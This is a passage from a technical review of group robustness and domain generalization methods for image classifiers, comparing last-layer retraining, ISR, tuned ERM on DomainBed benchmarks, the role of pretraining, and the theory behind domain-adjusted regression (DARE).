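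The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 89.0%, probably because the rare combinations of bird and background are much more common in the validation data than in the training data. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 63.8%. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, and balancing them again doesn't address the correlation between negation and the label.

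*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) also supports balancing classes when group labels are missing. On average across four datasets, refitting the last layer on class-balanced data reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without balancing.

Yang and colleagues also found a simple substitute for group labels in model selection, which is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Averaged over six datasets, this lost 1.8 points compared with an ideal choice, while choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0. The heavy losses that Idrissi and colleagues measured therefore come largely from relying on overall accuracy. Group labels still help in model selection, since worst-class selection lost 5.0 points on CelebA, and in training methods such as GroupDRO that are designed to use them.

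Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the positive predictions for some class were wrong. A chest X-ray classifier could then raise many more false alarms.

### Larger pretrained networks and newer methods

Improving the pretrained network can help as much as changing the training method. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which compares networks under several shifts at once, pretraining raised the average score of a ResNet-50 from 60.1 to 82.6 on controlled datasets and from 52.6 to 67.8 on real-world ones. Choosing a larger ResNet made much less difference. On shifts without a spurious correlation,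 however, some training methods, particularly data augmentation, did better than much larger models when combined with ImageNet pretraining.

In ISR's one test on a large pretrained model, which used frozen CLIP features, ISR-Mean improved little on a reweighted linear probe, consistent with the comparisons above. DFR scored higher on frozen ImageNet features, but the results aren't comparable, because the networks differ and DFR fitted its classifier to validation data.

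Recent papers still treat simple methods as the standard to beat. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) compares its method with class reweighting, DFR and several other forms of last-layer retraining, but doesn't list ISR among its baselines. Baseline scores can also vary widely between papers. ERM scores 48.0% on Living17 in this paper, 20 points higher than in Yang and colleagues' paper, although the two papers report identical ERM scores on Waterbirds and CelebA.

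*ProME* (2026) infers environments when the training data has no environment labels, but it still selects models on a validation set with group labels. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes resampling as a simple and effective baseline, but also discusses evidence that balancing can fail, depending on how well a pretrained network's features separate the subgroups.

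Researchers don't fully understand why refitting the last layer works so well. Hill and colleagues suspected that it works because held-out data counteract neural collapse, the tendency of a network trained for a long time to map every example of a class to nearly the same point. Their experiments didn't support this explanation.

### The case for ISR

One argument for ISR is that it needs fewer environment labels, because it uses them only to estimate means or covariances. With a tenth of the Waterbirds labels, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4%.

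DFR is hard to beat even in this comparison. A tenth of the training set is about 480 images, and Wang and colleagues also used the group labels of the 1,199 validation images to decide when to stop training. DFR used only those 1,199 validation labels and reached 92.9%. However, DFR started from better networks, and its balanced set contained more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the whole training set. Still, someone who can label a few hundred images would probably do better to refit the last layer on them.

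ISR needs less information from the group labels, which may matter more when some of them are wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) showed, in theory and in experiments, that errors in group labels harm last-layer retraining that relies on downsampling or upweighting. If a random tenth of the background labels in the Waterbirds training set were wrong, about two-thirds of the images labelled as waterbirds on land would actually show water, so a set balanced by these labels would still be badly unbalanced. The difference between the mean features of waterbirds labelled as on land and those labelled as on water would shrink to about a third of its true size, but its expected direction would stay the same, and ISR-Mean needs only the direction. This advantage is untested, because Wang and colleagues tested missing labels but not incorrect ones.

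ISR-Mean can also run when a group is missing from the training data. If there were no landbirds on water backgrounds, for example, nobody could build a balanced set of all four groups, but ISR-Mean could still estimate the background direction from the waterbirds.

The best argument for ISR is that it can help when balancing environments and classes doesn't, but these benchmarks don't test that. Their environment label is the spurious attribute itself, so balancing removes the correlation. In the linear Gaussian model, balancing would not remove it, because the spurious feature predicts the label *within* each environment. In the earlier example with one invariant and one spurious feature, the classes were already equally common in both environments, so there was nothing left to balance. Yet the classifier trained on the pooled data failed when the spurious mean flipped, and ISR-Mean didn't.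 Scans from several hospitals could have this structure if a marking on the images went with the diagnosis at every hospital, but more strongly at some than at others. Balancing hospitals and diagnoses would leave the marking as predictive as before. To use DFR, someone would have to notice the marking and label it, whereas ISR would require only knowing which hospital each scan came from.

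## How well does tuned empirical risk minimization do on unseen domains?

ERM is hard to beat on unseen domains when researchers tune it carefully. In the best-known comparison, from 2021, almost no method improved on ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Later methods have beaten that version of ERM by two to four points with a ResNet-50, and by more than ten with a network pretrained on a much larger image dataset. Most do so by preserving what the network learned in pretraining, and few look for features that are invariant across environments.

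### The benchmarks

Most studies use some or all of five image datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09) | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
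| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

In each test, researchers train a classifier on all domains but one, then measure its accuracy on the held-out domain. For PACS, they might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test on sketches. They repeat this for each domain and average the results. The score is ordinary accuracy, so a classifier can score well while failing on a small group within the held-out domain.

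These tests match the theorems' setting more closely than Waterbirds does, because the test environment is new. But they probably have too few environments for IRM's guarantee to apply.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for these datasets, but the scores were not comparable because the studies used different networks, data preparation and rules for choosing hyperparameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a common test suite called DomainBed and compared 14 algorithms under the same conditions.

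Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM and 13 competitors, up from eight in their 2020 preprint. The competitors include IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL, but not ISR or DARE. GroupDRO here treats each training domain as a group. Besides the five datasets above, they used two made from handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, the digits are rotated by a different angle in each domain. In their two-class Colored MNIST, the relation between colour and label varies between domains.

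For each algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of IRM's penalty. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for all the datasets except the two made from digits, and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes. They then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, for a total of 58,000 trained models.

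Three methods were used to choose among the 20 models. *Training-domain validation* holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on those images. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* retrains each model several times, leaving out a different training domain each time and testing on that domain. The hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy are then used to train a final model on all the training domains. *Oracle selection* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test domain, which would be impossible for a new domain.

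| Average accuracy over seven datasets | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 65.0% |
| Oracle selection | 68.7% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, but in their own table CORAL beat it by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. The seven-dataset average also makes the methods look more alike than they are, because with training-domain validation every method scored about 98% on Rotated MNIST and nearly all scored about 52% on Colored MNIST. On the other five datasets, CORAL averaged 64.6% and ERM 63.3%. This lead is still small, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, though their test was weak because they ran only three repetitions.

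Most of the gap between ERM and both IRM and GroupDRO came from DomainNet, where ERM scored 40.9%, IRM 33.9% and GroupDRO 33.3%. On the other six datasets, IRM's average was within half a point of ERM's. An algorithm that can behave like ERM when its penalty is set close to zero should rarely do much worse than ERM, so these methods were probably hard to optimize with DomainNet's 345 classes.

Some earlier improvements disappeared under equal conditions. RSC, which suppresses the most active features during training, had a published score of 87.8% on PACS but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, where ERM scored 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that their result didn't refute earlier work, because a better implementation might still beat ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) goes further and attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent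 evaluation.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Using a ResNet-50 instead of the smaller ResNet-18 raised ERM's seven-dataset average by almost four points.

### Choosing a model without the test domain

In ordinary supervised learning, validation data come from the same distribution as the test data, so the model that does best on one usually does well on the other. This does not hold for an unseen domain, so any selection rule depends on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

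Colored MNIST shows how badly tuned empirical risk minimization can do on an unseen domain. The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour predicts it 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, but the relation is reversed in the last domain, so a colour rule learned from the other two is right only 10% of the time there. If the reversed domain is the test domain, a classifier that uses only shape gets 75% on the validation images from the training domains and one that uses only colour gets about 85%, so training-domain validation selects the colour classifier.

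| Accuracy on the reversed domain | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 10.0% | 23.1% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Oracle selection | 28.7% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 31.1% |

IRM's 58.5% with oracle selection shows that some of its settings did reduce its reliance on colour. Those settings were less accurate on the training domains, so training-domain validation did not select them.

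Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the arrival of a new domain, but with two training domains, each copy trains on only one, so IRM has no second environment to compare. This method can also favour a model that has learned almost nothing. When the test domain was the one where colour is right 90% of the time, ERM scored 71.7% with training-domain validation and only 50.0% with leave-one-domain-out. This is probably because the two training domains had opposite relations between colour and label. A copy that learned colour from one was nearly always wrong on the other, so a model that was right half the time got a higher validation score.

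The model selection rule also has a large effect on natural photographs. On Terra Incognita, ERM's accuracy was 41.4% with leave-one-domain-out validation, 46.1% with training-domain validation and 53.0% with oracle selection. That range of almost 12 points is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of the 14 algorithms under training-domain validation. Researchers who compared their method under one rule with published scores under another could therefore report a large improvement that did not exist.

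IB-ERM, which adds an information bottleneck to ERM, has a published accuracy of 56.4% on Terra Incognita, ten points above the standard published figure for ERM. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM 49.0%, a gap of 1.3 points. A difference in selection rules may explain part of the change, since several DomainBed methods also scored well above 50% with oracle selection.

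More tuning doesn't help ERM on unseen domains when the model is selected using only training-domain data. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz increased the number of hyperparameter combinations on PACS from 20 to 100, accuracy with training-domain validation went from 85.5% to 85.2%. With oracle selection, which uses test-domain data, it rose from 86.7% to 88.0%. The larger search produced better models, but training-domain validation did not select them.

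Training-domain validation is still common, for example in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026). This method doesn't entirely prevent researchers from using information about the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can still choose the range of hyperparameters after seeing test results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalization contradictory for a similar reason: researchers repeatedly evaluate on the same "unseen" domains.

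Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several unseen domains at once, so that nobody can tune it to each one separately. On DomainNet and on NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by setting, they found that using three test domains instead of one reduced the accuracy advantage of oracle selection over ordinary validation by 35% to 79%.

### Improving ERM itself

DomainBed tuned ERM's learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept the default values of these settings and improved other parts of the training process. Their method, ERM++, has several components:

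- It trains until accuracy on validation images from the training domains stops improving, then lowers the learning rate and continues. After choosing the training length this way, it trains again on all the data, including the validation images.
- It starts from better pretrained weights. For a ResNet-50, these come from AugMix, a way of training on ImageNet that makes predictions consistent across distorted copies of an image.
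- It averages the network's weights over the course of training and uses the average as the final model.
- It trains the new final layer briefly before fine-tuning the rest, and lets the network's normalization layers adapt to the new data.

Teterwak and colleagues found that ERM++ raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 64.2% to 68.9% across PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. The gain was about seven points on Office-Home and DomainNet, but less than one on VLCS.

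| ResNet-50 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM++ | 68.9% |
| Without training the final layer first | 68.7% |
| Without automatic training length | 68.4% |
| Without adapting the normalization layers | 68.3% |
| Without retraining on all the data | 67.7% |
| Without the better pretrained weights | 67.6% |
| Without weight averaging | 65.9% |
| Ordinary ERM | 64.2% |

Weight averaging mattered most, though its exact effect is uncertain because the accuracies listed for the separate datasets average 63.9%, probably due to a misprint for PACS. The average includes weights from early in training, so it stays closer to the pretrained network. It also tends to lie in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes in the weights affect the predictions less. Neither effect depends on comparing environments.

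Pretrained weights with higher ImageNet accuracy do not always perform better on unseen domains. ERM++ averaged 66.6% on the benchmarks with the older standard weights, which reached 76.1% on ImageNet, but only 62.3% with a set of ResNet-50 weights that reached 80.4%. These results count against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's earlier suggestion that ImageNet accuracy was the main influence on performance in new domains.

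The effect of pretraining was even larger with ViT-B, a transformer network for images. ERM++ averaged 65.3% starting from a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet, 76.9% from CLIP, and 78.6% from DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million images without labels. Teterwak and colleagues report 61.1% for ordinary ERM with a ViT-B. Much of the 17.5-point gain from that baseline to ERM++ with DINOv2 therefore came from the starting weights, although better fine-tuning also helped.

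### Methods that do beat ERM

Several methods published after DomainBed consistently beat ordinary ERM. SWAD averages a network's weights over a stretch of training chosen using validation loss. MIRO discourages the fine-tuned features from losing information contained in the pretrained ones. DiWA fine-tunes many networks separately and averages their weights.

| Average accuracy, ResNet-50 | Added to ERM | Added to ERM++ |
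|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 64.5% | Not reported |
| MIRO | 65.9% | 69.4% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| DiWA | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| MIRO and SWAD together | 68.1% | Not reported |

DiWA's advantage of nearly four points over ERM shrinks to 0.4 over ERM++. SWAD needs validation data throughout training, so the fair comparison for its 68.0% is the 67.7% that ERM++ reached without retraining on all the data. DiWA used about 15 times as much training computation as a shorter version of ERM++ that scored slightly higher.

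SWAD, MIRO and DiWA do not search for features with a stable relation to the label. CORAL does compare domains, but adding it to SWAD raised the average by only 0.4 points. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms make their features invariant across the training domains but not on unseen ones, which may explain the small gain.

Some methods that compare domains have done better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 85.5% accuracy on PACS for Fishr, which makes the variance of the gradients similar across domains, compared with 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. In the same comparison, SAGM, an optimizer that looks for flat regions of the loss, reached 86.4%. EQRM, which minimizes a high quantile of the losses across domains, also beat ERM and most other baselines in *Algorithms for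 Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). That thesis warns against relying on average accuracy alone, and notes that four or six domains are too few for a meaningful test of performance on the worst domains, which EQRM aims to improve.

### How much comes from pretraining?

Yu and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning the whole network, using ERM and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. If the network learned most of what it needed from the training domains, fine-tuning should have performed clearly better.

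| Test accuracy | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| PACS, average | 67.3% | 85.3% |
| VLCS, average | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Fine-tuning helped greatly on sketches, which look least like ImageNet. It added nothing on photographs and reduced accuracy on Office-Home. Yu and colleagues conclude that many benchmark scores mainly measure how well a method uses its pretrained features. They recommend starting from weights learned without labels, because fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home with those weights. That result may only mean that features learned without labels are harder for a linear classifier to use, so it doesn't prove that less information about the test domain came from pretraining.

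On PACS, better features can leave domain generalization methods very little room to improve on ERM. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained with ERM on frozen CLIP features averaged 96.7% accuracy across the PACS domains and reached 90.9% on sketches. Giving the classifier domain information as well raised the average only to 96.8%.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tried to separate what the pretrained model already knew from what it learned afterwards. They used a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP turns both images and text into vectors. For each test image $I$, they measured the similarity between its vector and that of a phrase $T$ naming the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog":

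$$\text{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}.$$

They calculated this score before any fine-tuning. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the class name as text. They divided the remaining images at 0.21, where accuracy began to rise sharply. They trained every method on the original, undivided data.

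| Average accuracy over five datasets | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | Original test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Weight averaging | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
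| Reference model, also trained on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary ERM made CLIP worse on average, because fine-tuning on the training domains destroyed useful features. CLIPood, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and also uses CLIP's text encoder, beat ERM by 12.6 points, a much larger margin than any in DomainBed. But ERM was a weak baseline here. Teterwak and colleagues used recommended settings for each method instead of searching for the best ones, and simple weight averaging closed most of the gap.

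Their conclusion that current methods exploit pretraining and don't learn new features that generalize is stronger than the results support. CLIPood was six points below the reference model on well-aligned images and 19 points below it on poorly aligned ones, but Terra Incognita accounts for about two-thirds of that 19-point gap. On the other four datasets, CLIPood was within a point of the reference model on well-aligned images and about eight points below it on poorly aligned ones. It also beat ERM by ten points on the poorly aligned images, so its advantage wasn't confined to images that CLIP already handled well.

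Poorly aligned images are also harder for reasons unrelated to pretraining. The object often takes up only a small part of the picture, and even the reference model, which was trained on the test domain, scored 15 points lower on them.

### Are the test domains really unseen?

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images contains many sketches, cartoons and paintings, so a model pretrained on it has already seen other sketches like those in PACS. In small samples, the ERM++ paper found near-exact copies in LAION-400M of 9% of PACS images, 8% of Office-Home images and 7.5% of DomainNet images. It found none for VLCS or Terra Incognita.

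In earlier work, CLIP still generalized well after researchers removed training images very similar to the test sets. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions had remained in that training data, so the earlier result doesn't settle how well CLIP does on unseen domains. They therefore built a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, selected 57 million natural images from LAION and trained CLIP from scratch on those alone.

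| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The test sets for renditions included the drawings and paintings in DomainNet. Training without renditions cut accuracy on them by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. The same pattern appeared with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap.

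Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found that an image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, while the image's alignment with its label predicted it strongly. These findings are compatible, because a model may need examples of a style to learn it without needing a close match for each test image, and it may fail to learn from some of the examples it has.

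Pretraining on sketches is a good solution for recognizing sketches, but it makes the theorems harder to test. The theorems state that comparing the training environments is enough to handle a new one, and a high score on PACS is little evidence for that if the network had already learned about sketches from the web.

### Other data and newer comparisons

*WILDS* (2020) collects datasets from practical applications, including satellite images and tissue samples, generally with many more training domains than DomainBed. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO still generally failed to improve on ERM, so a shortage of training domains can't be the only reason such methods fail to beat it. The main exception was CivilComments, a test of subpopulation shift, where GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst subpopulation from 56.0% to 70.0%.

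The ERM++ paper found no copies of two of these datasets in LAION, so they also provide a test of pretraining. On satellite images, ERM++ scored 48.1% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and 54.8% with DINOv2. On tissue samples, the scores were 89.4% and 95.9%. The networks differ in design as well as pretraining, so the data may not account for the whole gain. CLIP without fine-tuning scored only 19.7% on the satellite images and 55.3% on the tissue samples, so much of what the network needed for these tasks came from the training domains.

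ERM has also been competitive outside image recognition. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives in two settings and found none that significantly beat ERM in either. In one setting, ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that could have been due to chance.

New methods for images don't always beat ERM either. In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), a new method scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below ERM on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but four standard benchmarks are too few for the test used to confirm a consistent difference. The test treats each dataset as one observation and calculates how often randomly assigning signs to the differences would give a result at least as extreme. With four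 datasets there are 16 possible sign patterns, so the $p$-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125, even when one method scores higher on every dataset.

A method can look more useful on frozen features than it does after fine-tuning. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of two to four points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home for a method that tries to recover the causes of the label from frozen features. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18 and tested on PACS photographs, the method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are a poor test because ERM had already reached 93.2% on them with frozen features. But on PACS as a whole, Yu and colleagues gained 18 points with ERM by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 instead of freezing it.

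## What does domain-adjusted regression gain on frozen features?

On frozen features, domain-adjusted regression (DARE) beats ERM by about three points on Office-Home, two on DomainNet and one on PACS, and roughly matches it on VLCS. Most of the DomainNet gain comes from giving every training domain equal weight, which requires no new theory. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed DARE in 2022, after an experiment on why networks fail in a new domain.

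### Features or classifier?

A network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can fail on sketches because its features contain too little information about sketches, or because its final classifier uses that information badly. Scores for whole networks, like those in DomainBed, don't show which is the cause.

Rosenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on its features. They included labelled images from the test domain in the classifier's training data and measured its accuracy on other images from that domain. They call this "cheating" because nobody has labelled images from a truly unseen domain.

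The classifier was 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best methods at the time. It also came close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all the domains, including the test domain. On a few domains it was about five points behind that network, and on some it was ahead.

With 2,048 features per image, a linear classifier might do well on almost any set of features. But when this was tested, a classifier given the same help on features from a pretrained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning did much worse, so fine-tuning on the other domains must have made the test domain easier to classify. The pattern held with fewer features, although the advantage over ordinary ERM became smaller.

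The experiment shows that a single linear classifier on ERM's features can do well on both the training domains and the test domain, but not that this classifier can be found from the training domains alone. Suppose a feature hardly varies among photographs, paintings and cartoons, but separates dogs from horses in sketches. The right weight for that feature can be learned from labelled sketches, but not from images in the other three domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is learning a robust classifier, but their results are equally consistent with a lack of labels from the new domain being the bottleneck.

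They also infer that a small amount of test-domain data would be enough to retrain the last layer. Their own classifier was probably trained on a large amount, since they used DomainBed's default split, which puts 80% of each domain's images in the training set. Deep feature reweighting supports the claim better because it worked on Waterbirds with about 500 images, though Waterbirds has no new domain.

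### How DARE works

ISR removes feature directions that differ between environments. DARE corrects for some of the differences instead, so that the classifier can still use those directions. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a network with ERM on the training domains, freeze it, and record the last-layer features $x$ of every training image.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$ of the features in each domain $e$.
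3. Multiply each domain's features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$. After this whitening step, every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated.
4. Fit one logistic regression to the whitened features from all domains. Require it to give every class the same probability at each domain's average feature vector.
5. At test time, multiply the features by the average of the training domains' whitening matrices, because the test domain's covariance is unknown.

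In symbols, DARE solves

$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big) = \tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1} \ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $\beta$ contains a column of weights for each of the $k$ classes, $\ell$ is the logistic loss, and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. In practice, Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The problem is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can with IRM.

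The constraint is there because the test domain's mean is also unknown. Full whitening would subtract each domain's mean, but the constraint keeps the mean from affecting the prediction, so there is no need to subtract it. Estimating the test mean from the training domains instead gave much lower accuracy, because the means vary a lot between domains. However, the constraint also gives every class equal probability at the average image, which is a poor fit when one class is much more common than the others.

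The covariances are also hard to estimate, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries and many domains have fewer images than features. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore move each estimate a tenth of the way towards the identity matrix, or a hundredth of the way on DomainNet, which has far more images.

An example with one feature shows how DARE differs from IRM. Suppose a hidden feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and each unit of it raises the log-odds of the positive class by 2 in every domain. The network's output equals the hidden feature in one training domain and is four times as large in the other. The best weight on the output is then 2 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second, so IRM's constraint would rule the feature out. DARE divides the output by its standard deviation in each domain, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so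 the best weight becomes 2 in both.

At test time, DARE multiplies the output by the average of 1 and 1/4, which is 0.625. If the output in the test domain is three times the hidden feature, DARE predicts that each unit of the hidden feature changes the log-odds by 3.75 instead of 2. The prediction is overconfident but has the right sign. If the test domain reverses the feature, however, DARE gets the sign wrong. A feature and its negative have the same variance, so whitening can't correct a reversal.

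### The worst-case guarantee

The theorems assume that each domain shifts and distorts the same hidden features:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + b_e, \qquad y = \mathbf{1}\{\beta^{*\top}\epsilon + \eta \ge 0\}, \qquad x = A_e\,\epsilon.$$

The random part $\epsilon_0$ has mean zero and may have a different distribution in each domain. The vector $b_e$ is the domain's shift, $A_e$ is its linear distortion, and $\eta$ is noise. The true weights $\beta^*$ are the same in every domain. The model uses the network's features as $x$ and assumes that fine-tuning has already undone most of the nonlinearity in the images. The proof also assumes that all the matrices $A_e$ have the same right singular vectors, so that each domain's covariance determines its distortion.

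With unlimited data from each training domain, the regression version of DARE finds $\hat\Pi\beta^*$, where $\hat\Pi$ sets the true weights $\beta^*$ to zero in the directions of the training shifts $b_e$ and leaves them unchanged in all perpendicular directions. For classification with Gaussian hidden features, the solution points in the same direction but may be shorter. With three training domains, the constraint removes at most three of the 2,048 directions, so whitening affects far more of the feature space than the constraint.

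The main theorem considers an adversary who sees the classifier and then chooses the test domain's shift and distortion. In the directions that DARE has dropped, the adversary can cause any amount of variation. Three limits apply otherwise:

- The test domain's shift has length at most $\rho$.
- In the directions that DARE keeps, whitening errors are small enough that the true weights still predict the log-odds better than always guessing even odds.
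- Whitening errors carry only a limited amount of the kept directions into the dropped ones. A constant $B$ sets this limit.

Under these limits, the worst-case excess risk of DARE is

$$(1+\rho^2)\big(\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2 + 2B\,\lVert\hat\Pi\beta^*\rVert\,\lVert(I-\hat\Pi)\beta^*\rVert\big),$$

where excess risk is the average squared error in the predicted log-odds. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk. Any weight on a dropped direction lets the adversary make the error arbitrarily large. ERM normally puts some weight on these directions, so its worst-case risk has no upper limit.

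The guarantee is much less impressive when DARE is compared with a trivial predictor. Always guessing even odds has a worst-case risk of $(1+\rho^2)\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$, which is also DARE's value when $B=0$, except that DARE's risk can approach this value without reaching it. When $B$ is positive, the formula generally gives DARE a higher worst-case risk than guessing, so the claim that DARE is optimal appears to hold only for $B=0$. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer DARE to ERM in the worst case, but it doesn't show that DARE will be accurate.

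The limit on whitening errors also excludes some ordinary domains. In the one-feature example, it rules out a reversed feature and any test domain where the output is more than 3.2 times the hidden feature. This excludes the second training domain, where the factor is 4, even though DARE's predictions there have the right sign.

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that some limit on new kinds of variation is unavoidable, because a model can't learn to handle variation that never occurs in its training data. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies this problem for linear models with additive shifts. It finds that invariance-based methods help much less when some test shifts are in directions unseen in training. The methods fall further short of the best achievable result as the shifts get stronger and a larger share of them is new.

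### How many environments DARE needs

In a separate theorem, the training shifts $b_e$ are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_b$. The shifts vary in every direction except the invariant ones. DARE recovers the best invariant predictor exactly, with probability one, once the number of environments $E$ reaches the rank of $\Sigma_b$.

For fewer environments, the theorem uses the effective rank $r = \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_b)/\lVert\Sigma_b\rVert$. If $E$ is at least $r$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the extra risk is at most a constant times

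$$\frac{\lVert\Sigma_b\rVert}{\xi}\,\Big(\sqrt{r/E} + \max(t, \sqrt{t})\Big),$$

where $t = \log(1/\delta)/E$ and $\xi$ is the smallest gap between successive eigenvalues of $\Sigma_b$. The constant depends on the whitening error. Rosenfeld and colleagues present this as the first guarantee in which the error falls gradually, here as $1/\sqrt{E}$, instead of disappearing at a threshold.

However, the gradual part is not very informative. The proof bounds the extra risk by the distance between the subspace that DARE keeps and the truly invariant one. It measures this distance by the largest effect that the difference between the two projections can have on a unit vector, which is always exactly 1 for subspaces of different dimensions. DARE keeps too many dimensions while $E$ is below the rank, so the distance stays at 1 until $E$ reaches the rank and then drops to 0.

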